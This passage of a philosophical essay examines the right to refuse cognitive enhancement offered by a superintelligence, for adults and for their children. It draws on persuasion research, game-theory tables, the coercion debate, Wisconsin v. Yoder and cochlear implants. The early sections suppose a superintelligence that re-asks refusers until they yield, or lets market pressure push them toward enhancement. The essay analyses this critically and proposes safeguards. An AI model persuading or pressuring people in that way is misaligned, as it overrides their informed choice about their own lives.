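A second problem is that people who refuse can be asked again, while a single yes, even on a bad day, changes a person permanently. Suppose the superintelligence talks to 1,000 refusers every week, and each conversation has a 5 per cent chance of success. After a year, only about 69 of them would still be refusing. The actual number would be higher, because the people who held out longest would probably be the hardest to persuade.

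The effect of a conversation also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after they had taken part, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither they nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. People lost nothing by holding an opinion about policy for a few months and then dropping it, but someone who accepted a permanent treatment during those months would have to live with a decision she might otherwise have abandoned.

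This suggests some fairly simple protections. The superintelligence could make one offer and present the best arguments on both sides, slowly enough for Ruth to think of replies. If she accepted, it could wait ten months without raising the subject and then ask her to confirm. She could also consult a separate AI that had no stake in her answer. Telling her she is talking to a machine would be honest but would probably protect her less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

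A supporter of enhancement could object that the waiting period would deprive Ruth of ten months of a better life. If the treatment is as good as the superintelligence believes, that is a real loss, but it is small compared with the decades she would have afterwards. And if she still wanted the treatment at the end of the period, nobody could attribute her acceptance to one unusually persuasive conversation.

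### A race that nobody wants to run

Transhumanists usually promise that enhancement will be a personal choice, but one person's choice can change what another person's choice costs.

Suppose two workers want the same job, which is worth 100 to each. If both are enhanced or neither is, they have equal chances, so the job is worth an average of 50 to each. If only one is enhanced, that worker always gets it. A worker who is enhanced loses things they value, such as old friendships or an interest, worth 20 to them. The table gives the first worker's result and then the second's.

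| | Second worker declines | Second worker enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **First worker declines** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **First worker enhances** | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

The first worker does better by enhancing whether the second declines (80 rather than 50) or enhances (30 rather than 0). The second worker reasons in the same way, so both enhance and get 30 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had declined. Nobody threatened them, and neither made a mistake. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

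The workers lose because the employer has only one post to fill, whatever they do. Suppose enhancement also lets each worker produce new wealth worth 50, which he keeps whether or not he gets the post. If both enhance, each now ends up with 80 instead of 30, more than the 50 each had at the start. They still cannot realistically decline, but most people would not complain about a race that left everyone richer.

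A person who would lose more from enhancement has a different complaint. Suppose Ruth competes with Omar for the post, and she values what she would lose through enhancement at 70, while he values his loss at 20. If both enhance, he nets 80 and she nets 30. If she alone declines, she gets nothing, so she enhances. Their combined total rises from 100 to 110, but Ruth falls from 50 to 30 because she cared more about what she lost than about the extra money. New wealth can thus make the race a gain for society while leaving the pressure on her just as strong.

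### Whether competitive pressure is coercion

Peter Lawler, a political scientist who served on President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, thought that enhancement would end in coercion. In Reason's *Is Transhumanism Coercive?*, the science journalist Ronald Bailey reported and rejected his arguments after debating him at Wheaton College. Lawler imagined drugs that make doctors cleverer and surgeons more dexterous. No law would require doctors to take them, but patients would avoid doctors who didn't. He also imagined a gloomy professor who believes he learns something true about the human condition from his moods. The professor's colleagues use drugs that make them more productive and better company, and he has to give up the moods and the insight to keep up with them.

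Bailey replied that Lawler was confusing coercion with competition. Coercion uses force or intimidation to make a person comply against her will. Competition is rivalry for something several people want, and liberal societies use it to allocate money and status. Bailey argued that competition makes people richer, healthier and generally freer, and that transhumanists, whose opponents want the state to halt their research, have the most to fear from coercion.

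Writers in *The New Atlantis*, a journal critical of transhumanism, take a position closer to Lawler's. One argues in a post that governments are not the only things that restrict freedom, citing the spread of doping in professional baseball and of stimulants among students. In both cases people choose for themselves, but under pressure from what others have chosen. The writer describes this as a kind of prisoner's dilemma and does not call it coercion. Charles Rubin goes further in a passage the journal reprinted from his book *Eclipse of Man*. He argues that free choices to enhance add up to an "aggregate necessity". He calls this coercion and says that transhumanists are counting on it to change people's minds.

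One reader of the baseball post thought the comparison with government went too far. He contrasted friends who encourage a teenager to smoke with someone who ties him down and forces a cigarette into his mouth. The post's author replied by asking whether the average teenager feels more pressure from the law that makes him wear clothes in public or from friends who won't accept him unless he smokes. Both have a point, because the pressure a person feels is a poor guide to whether anyone has wronged him, but it does affect how free he is to say no.

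Baseball is close to the first version of the game, because a league has a fixed number of titles and doping mostly changes who wins them. Lawler's doctors are closer to the second, because patients gain from better surgeons. Bailey's claim that competition enriches everyone is therefore plausible for doctors but weak for baseball players. Even for doctors, Bailey concedes that "to stay in the game, everyone must constantly upgrade their skills", which is roughly Lawler's complaint.

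Bailey's definition is still the better one for deciding when to use the law. If being outcompeted counted as coercion, every applicant who lost a job to someone more able could claim that the winner had coerced him. Protecting Ruth's chances by stopping Omar from enhancing would also mean using force against him. But Ruth may still be unfree in a way that matters, because she could win every case in court and still be unable to find work. The New Atlantis' *Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos*, a reply to Bailey, draws on Alexis de Tocqueville's writing about American democracy in the 1830s to argue that severe social coercion can exist alongside full legal protection for minorities.

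Bailey offered the Amish as evidence that unenhanced people could live peacefully beside an enhanced majority. Lawler answered that he did not want to be reduced to living like them. Another contributor to The New Atlantis pointed out that the Amish way of life came out of a series of painful schisms, and that people who rejected brain implants would lose ordinary social and commercial relations with nearly everyone else. Communities like these may suit people who already share a faith and a way of life. Ruth shares neither, and if she left her town to live among refusers, she might lose much of what she declined enhancement to keep.

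Both sides were writing about markets, which nobody controls. The reader who described the teenagers himself noted that social pressure, unlike a government, is decentralised. A superintelligence would blur the distinction. It could predict that a race for jobs would leave Ruth with no alternative, and might easily prevent that. If it let the race go on because it wanted her enhanced, it would be using her neighbours to apply pressure it had promised not to apply itself. Even on Bailey's definition, that is much closer to a penalty for refusing than to ordinary competition.

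### Amodei's opt-out problem

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei uses the term "opt-out problem" for the possibility that some people will reject the benefits of AI, as opponents of vaccines reject vaccines. He fears a feedback loop in which the people least able to make good decisions turn down the technologies that would help them decide better. They would fall further behind and might become a "dystopian underclass". He doesn't think it is ethically acceptable to coerce people, and proposes to improve their understanding of science, perhaps with help from AI.

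The loop is a serious worry for anyone who defends a right to refuse, because the right is strongest when the person understands what she is refusing. Ruth understood the first treatment. If the tenth depends on ideas that only people who have had the previous nine can follow, she will be refusing something she can't assess, which makes a trustworthy adviser more valuable to her.

Amodei expects the problem to "peter out" because movements against technology have usually been "more bark than bite". He says most people adopt new technology in the end, at least where individuals decide for themselves. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that they changed their minds about it. As the post in The New Atlantis notes, early users of mobile phones gained advantages that put pressure on everyone else to buy one. Amodei's statistics would look the same whether refusers came to want enhancement,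 which would resolve the problem, or accepted it because they couldn't earn a living without it. In the second case, his objection to coercion would have done little for them.

### Remedies

Several policies could make it easier to refuse. Their effects are easiest to see in the first version of the game, where enhancement costs 20 and creates no new wealth. The table does not show who pays for the policies.

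| Policy | Both decline | One enhances (refuser, enhanced) | Both enhance | What the workers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 each | 0, 80 | 30 each | Both enhance |
| An income of 40 for everyone | 90 each | 40, 120 | 70 each | Both enhance |
| A payment of 40 to refusers only | 90 each | 40, 80 | 30 each | Both decline |
| The post is open only to refusers | 50 each | 100, −20 | −20 each | Both decline |
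| The employer must ignore enhancement | 50 each | 50, 30 | 30 each | Both decline |

A guaranteed income raises every payoff by the same amount, so it doesn't remove the reason to enhance, but it leaves a refuser who loses the competition for the post with 40 instead of nothing. If 40 is enough to live on, she can decide that the post isn't worth what enhancement would take from her, whereas somebody facing hunger can't. Amodei thinks a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer to an economy in which AI does most of the work. It is a small part of the answer here too, but the other parts depend on it, because a refuser can turn down a bad bargain only if she has enough to live on without it.

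Paying refusers changes the incentive if the payment exceeds 30. When enhancement creates wealth, some of that wealth can fund the payment. In the version where Ruth would lose 70, Omar ends up with 130 if he enhances and she declines. He could give her 50 and keep 80, which would leave her as well off as before anyone was enhanced and him 30 better off. The scheme would still be hard to run. Some people who had no intention of enhancing anyway would claim to be refusers, and taxpayers might resent supporting people who could work if they accepted a free treatment. The payment also wouldn't replace Ruth's job, which may have been part of the life she liked.

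Protected occupations would give her one. They make most sense where being unenhanced is part of the point, as in a sports league for ordinary athletes, or where a post mainly confers rank. They are harder to justify for surgeons, because if an enhanced surgeon would save ten more patients a year, reserving the post for refusers would mean ten more deaths a year.

Anti-discrimination law works well in the game, and better still when enhancement creates new wealth. If the employer may not consider enhancement, Ruth declines it and keeps her even chance at the post, worth 50, while Omar enhances for the wealth it lets him produce and ends up with 80. But this result assumes that they would do the job equally well. Where they wouldn't, the law could bar employers from rejecting refusers who meet the standard the job requires, while letting them hire for ability above that standard when other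 people's safety depends on it. This would protect Lawler's professor but not his surgeons. Someone independent would have to check the standard, because employers might set it higher than necessary.

The competition for jobs might also end without intervention, because a superintelligence able to enhance Ruth could presumably do her job and Omar's. People would then have no reason to enhance for a salary. They might still compete for the best house on the street, political influence or someone's affection. Neither a guaranteed income nor a law restraining employers would help Ruth there, since each of these contests has only one winner however rich the town becomes, and none involves an employer.

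## Who decides for the children of people who refuse

Suppose Ruth has a baby daughter, Leah, and declines the treatment on her behalf as well. Sandberg limited morphological freedom to informed, consenting adults, so the right that protects Ruth's choice about her own brain does not settle what she may withhold from Leah. Leah is too young to say that she likes the life she has, and whoever decides for her will shape her before she can form a view of her own.

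### The right to an open future

In a 1980 paper, the philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote that children share some rights with adults, such as the right not to be assaulted, while other rights, such as the free exercise of religion, belong only to autonomous adults. He thought children also have two kinds of rights of their own. Dependency rights are claims to food, shelter and care, which children can't get for themselves. Rights-in-trust are rights that a child can't use yet but will have as an adult, and other people can violate them in advance. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) repeats Feinberg's example of cutting off a child's legs, which violates her right to walk in the future.

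Feinberg called these rights-in-trust the child's right to an open future. A trustee has to protect them, sometimes from the child herself or her parents, so that she reaches adulthood with as many options as possible.

The right can support either decision about Leah. If she stays unenhanced in a town of posthumans, she may never be able to follow their science or do most of their jobs. If she has the treatment, she may find her mother's way of life as dull as an adult finds a toddler's toys, and communities of refusers may not accept her.

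Counting options doesn't resolve this. Suppose Leah could take up any of 100 ways of life without the treatment and any of 1,000 with it, but only 40 of the original 100 would be among the 1,000. Treatment would give her more options overall, but it would close off 60 lives she could have had, perhaps including her mother's. Feinberg also wanted upbringing to follow a child's natural tendencies. That helps a parent choose between violin and gymnastics, but it helps less here because the treatment would change those tendencies. Judging by the tendencies she inherited would automatically rule out treatment, and it is not obvious why we should defer to the genes she happened to get.

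People have mostly invoked Feinberg's right to an open future against cloning, genetic selection and genetic engineering, though *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* reports considerable dispute about how these would threaten it. In *No right to an open future*, Millum denies that any such distinctive right exists and argues that whatever is sound in the idea follows from the child's interests or from other, uncontroversial rights. If he is right, we would have to ask directly what is good for Leah, and a superintelligence could probably answer that better than Ruth. Feinberg's version at least gives weight to letting Leah decide as an adult.

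### The Amish and the last years of school

The US Supreme Court faced a milder form of the problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three fathers from Amish churches had taken their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. A county court fined each father $5. The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers six to one, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

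Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the state had a strong interest in educating children but denied that it overrode every other interest. He found that high school threatened the Amish religious way of life, which was built on not conforming to the world. He also found that Wisconsin had not shown that another year or two of school would do much good, and that the Amish supported themselves and trained their teenagers for work.

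Justice Byron White agreed with the result but found the case closer than the majority did. He thought eight grades of school had taught the children the basic skills they needed, so the case would have been very different if their parents had kept them out of school altogether. *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (Morgan, 1986) notes White's point that many Amish children leave the community as adults and have to make their way in the wider world.

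Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. He argued that a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with Amish tradition. Douglas wanted the Court to hear from the children before granting the exemption. Frieda had testified that her own religious views were against high school, so he agreed with the majority about her father but not about the other two fathers. Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested the children disagreed with their parents.

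The ruling would not help Ruth in court, because it protects religious practice and her objection is not religious. Nor would *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), in which the Court relied on *Yoder* to let Maryland parents withdraw their children from lessons using LGBTQ-themed storybooks. The Court's reasoning in *Yoder* is more relevant to her than the legal rule. It tolerated the parents' choice partly because the choice did the children little harm. Someone who leaves the Amish at 18 can still go back to school, but Leah can't go back to infancy to be enhanced. White's concern about basic skills also counts against Ruth if an enhanced memory ever becomes as necessary as reading. Douglas's solution of asking the child works with a 15-year-old, but not with a baby.

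### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant bypasses damaged parts of the inner ear and stimulates the hearing nerve. Most doctors regard it as treatment, but many members of the Deaf community, which has its own language, say they have nothing to treat. Ruth might say the same to posthumans who classed her daughter's mind as disabled.

Cochlear implants work better when children receive them early, because young children learn spoken language most easily. John Niparko and colleagues (2010) followed 188 American children, all implanted before the age of five, for three years after surgery. Their comprehension improved by 10.4 points a year on a language test, while their scores before surgery had predicted a gain of 5.4. The annual gain was about 1.1 points larger for each year earlier a child had the operation. American regulators first approved implants for children in 1990, with a minimum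 age of two, and had lowered the minimum to nine months by 2020.

Results still vary widely. Ann Geers and colleagues (2017) studied 97 children with implants. More than 70 per cent of those whose families had not signed with them developed spoken language typical of their age, compared with 39 per cent of those who had been around sign language for three years or more. This doesn't establish that signing holds children back, since families may keep signing because a child is struggling to speak. Even among the children whose families had not signed, a substantial minority did not develop spoken language typical of their age.

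In 1991 the US National Association of the Deaf condemned the approval of cochlear implants for children. By 2000 it accepted that parents could choose them, but urged families to use sign language too. One objection to the implants is that surgeons operate on a healthy child who can't consent. Another is that a child may end up fluent in no language if her parents rely on an implant that works badly, though teaching her to sign as well largely answers this. A third is that implants shrink the Deaf community, leaving fewer people to sign with. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so people outside the community usually make the decision.

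The third objection matters for refusers because if a superintelligence respected every adult's refusal but enhanced every child, unenhanced human life would end within a lifetime. This would be a real loss to Ruth, who might grow old with nobody like her. But Leah doesn't owe it to her mother's community to stay unenhanced, any more than a deaf child owes it to the Deaf community to stay deaf.

The user of an implant can also take off the external part and be deaf again, although the surgery may have destroyed some natural hearing. Leah's treatment may not be reversible in this way, because she couldn't take off a new set of interests. A girl who has an early implant and also learns to sign can later live mainly among hearing people or mainly among Deaf people. If her parents wait until she is 18, she will probably never get the full benefit for spoken language, so acting early leaves her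 more choice in this case.

### Selecting a child or altering one

The decision could also come before Leah exists, if Ruth uses IVF and has several embryos to choose from. Under Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, in its 2001 version, prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, one whose life they can expect to be at least as good as the others'. In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* (2009), Savulescu and Kahane say that couples have "a significant moral reason" to select the child they can expect to enjoy the most wellbeing. They use wellbeing rather than normality as the standard, so they count a trait as a disability when it tends to lower a particular person's wellbeing in her circumstances.

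The principle is much narrower than a duty to enhance one's children. It is about which child to have, not what to do to a child one already has, and it isn't meant as a legal duty.

In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007), Sparrow objects that Savulescu's original argument confuses reasons with obligations. Parents have some reason to want the best for their children, but it doesn't follow that they must try to have the best child possible. He also argues that the principle would make parents complicit in racism and homophobia, because a child with the traits a prejudiced society favours can expect an easier life. He concludes that an obligation to choose the best child resembles the old eugenics more than Savulescu admits.

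The later wording answers the first objection by presenting the principle as a reason that other reasons can outweigh. It also partly answers the second, since refusing to serve a prejudice could be one of those other reasons. Savulescu has also argued that discrimination should be remedied by reforming society, not by interfering with reproduction. But the principle still gives parents in a prejudiced society some reason to select the favoured traits, and many people will think it should give them none.

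Selecting a child also differs from altering one because selection may leave no one worse off. Suppose Ruth can choose between embryo A, which would have a life worth 60, and embryo B, which would have a life worth 80. She chooses A, who becomes Leah. Leah can't complain that she missed a life worth 80, because that life would have been another child's. Her only alternative was never to exist. This is the non-identity problem, best known from Derek Parfit's work. It applies far beyond IVF. *Justice Unconceived* explains that a child conceived at a different time would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different child.

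Now suppose the superintelligence could edit embryo A and raise the value of Leah's life from 60 to 80. If Ruth declines, Leah herself misses out on 20 units and can blame Ruth, just as she could blame whoever approved an edit that went wrong. Savulescu's principle avoids the non-identity problem because it compares lives without claiming that anyone is harmed, but an outsider has little reason to use force over a choice that has no victim. With editing, Leah could be a victim whether Ruth accepts or declines. The distinction between selecting and editing becomes less clear as edits get larger, because an embryo with thousands of changed genes might count as a different child.

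The distinction also affects a dispute between Pearce's website and Agar. Agar thinks that parents may enhance their children but needn't make them as happy as possible. He points out that people whom geneticists call anxious or depressed can seem cautious or sombre to others, and lead worthwhile lives. BLTC's *Liberal Eugenics?* replies that a bad choice of genes can harm a child as much as abuse. It compares such parents with Jehovah's Witnesses who deny their child a life-saving blood transfusion. The comparison fails if parents only choose between embryos, because the child they have is no worse off. It is stronger if they refuse to edit an embryo. However, courts order transfusions to save a child's life, but don't require parents to provide the best childhood available.

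BLTC's better argument is that raising mood widens the range of things people find rewarding. Severe depression closes off much of a person's life, so an edit that prevented it would probably give Leah a more open future. If she were going to be cheerful anyway, it is less clear that the edit would give her many more options.

It also matters whether the child can later undo the choice. A comment under *[Request]: Use “Epilogenics” instead of “Eugenics” in most circumstances* leans towards letting deaf parents deliberately have a deaf child, particularly if the child can reverse the condition. Results from implants suggest that an adult deaf from birth could only partly reverse it.

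### The freedom to have unenhanced children

In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), Nina Panickssery rejects the view that humanity should choose to let superior AIs replace it. She prefers her own kind as she prefers her own family, without arguing that biological humans have special objective value. She would not sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder people. But she accepts very gradual improvement if each generation endorses the next, and might even edit herself gene by gene into a distant descendant if she could reflect on each step.

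One commenter thought the essayist was also worried that people might lose the freedom to have unenhanced children. After reflection, most people might decide that deliberately creating an unenhanced human was a form of child abuse, because the child would be prone to suffering or have a much worse life than was possible. An AI that faithfully followed humanity's considered values could then forbid it. Another commenter answered that if the essay could convince humanity, extrapolated volition should already account for its argument. The reply was that influence might work differently during extrapolation, and that the result might depend on people's initial opinions.

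If giving a child a life much worse than the best possible one counts as abuse, nearly every parent in history was abusive. A supporter of the abuse charge can answer that earlier parents had no alternative, so abuse, like harm on Harris's definition, depends on what is available. But today's parents could also do more for their children than they do, and we normally call parents abusive only when a child's life falls below some decent minimum. Ruth's own life is well above that minimum, and Leah's probably would be too.

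In another exchange, commenters discussed whether people with different values could simply live apart. One thought that most disagreements about how people live needn't lead to conflict, because different things can happen to different communities. A second described a case in which more land or money would not help either side. A strict religious community wants children and considers leaving the faith terrible. If outsiders leave it alone, it may indoctrinate its children so thoroughly that none of them can leave. If outsiders require lessons about other ways of life, parents will live in fear that a child will leave the faith.

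This is a serious problem for coexistence, which works best when each group's choices affect only its own consenting members. Refusers could face the same conflict with posthumans who cared about the refusers' children. Compromise may still be possible, as in *Yoder*, where the children had eight years of ordinary schooling before their parents took over.

### When a treatment works only early

A society that can safely enhance children could let parents decide, enhance every child by default, or wait until the child can decide.

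The first rule gives the decision to people who usually know and love the child. But *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) argues that custodial parents have far fewer rights over their children than most people think, and must make sure that it is in the child's best interest for them to hold those rights. The second rule has to specify who can opt out. Defaults for adults mostly affect people who never get round to choosing, but Ruth would certainly opt out for Leah, so in Leah's case the second rule differs from the first only if parents can't opt out.

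| Rule | The treatment works at any age | The treatment works only in infancy |
|---|---|---|
| Parents decide, and Ruth refuses | Leah can accept it at 18 | Leah never has it |
| Enhancement by default, with no opt-out | Leah loses a choice she could have made herself | Leah has it whether or not she would have wanted it |
| Postponement | Leah decides at 18 | Leah never has it |

Postponing the decision until the child can make it is the best rule for a treatment that works at any age. The rule fails when the treatment works only early in life, because Leah would be too old to benefit by the time she could choose. Waiting then amounts to refusing for her, and a trustee who waits has failed to preserve a valuable option.

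Whether to wait therefore depends heavily on how much of the benefit would remain after the delay. Suppose that treating Leah as a baby gains her 20 units if she would have wanted it and loses her 40 if she would not, and that she would choose correctly at 18. If treatment at 18 would still give 90 per cent of the benefit, waiting loses her 2 units if she wants it and saves her 40 if she doesn't. Treating her as a baby is then better only if the chance that she would want it is above about 95 per cent. If treatment at 18 would give no benefit, that threshold falls to two-thirds.

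Even a superintelligence may not be able to determine that chance, because it depends on which adult Leah we ask. An enhanced Leah would probably be glad of the treatment, and a Leah who had grown up happily with Ruth might be glad she never had it. We could give priority to the values Ruth already held, but a baby has none, so neither later self has an obvious claim to decide.

A superintelligence could try to remove the deadline. It might develop a version that works at 18, or a harmless early step that keeps the brain ready for the treatment without otherwise changing it. It could also split the treatment, giving the part that prevents severe depression in infancy and leaving intelligence until later. If Leah's intelligence still had to be raised early and she could expect a good life either way, somebody would have to choose for her. Ruth has a reasonable claim to make that choice, since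 she will bring Leah up. That claim would be much weaker if Leah were likely to grow up unable to support herself or understand the people around her.
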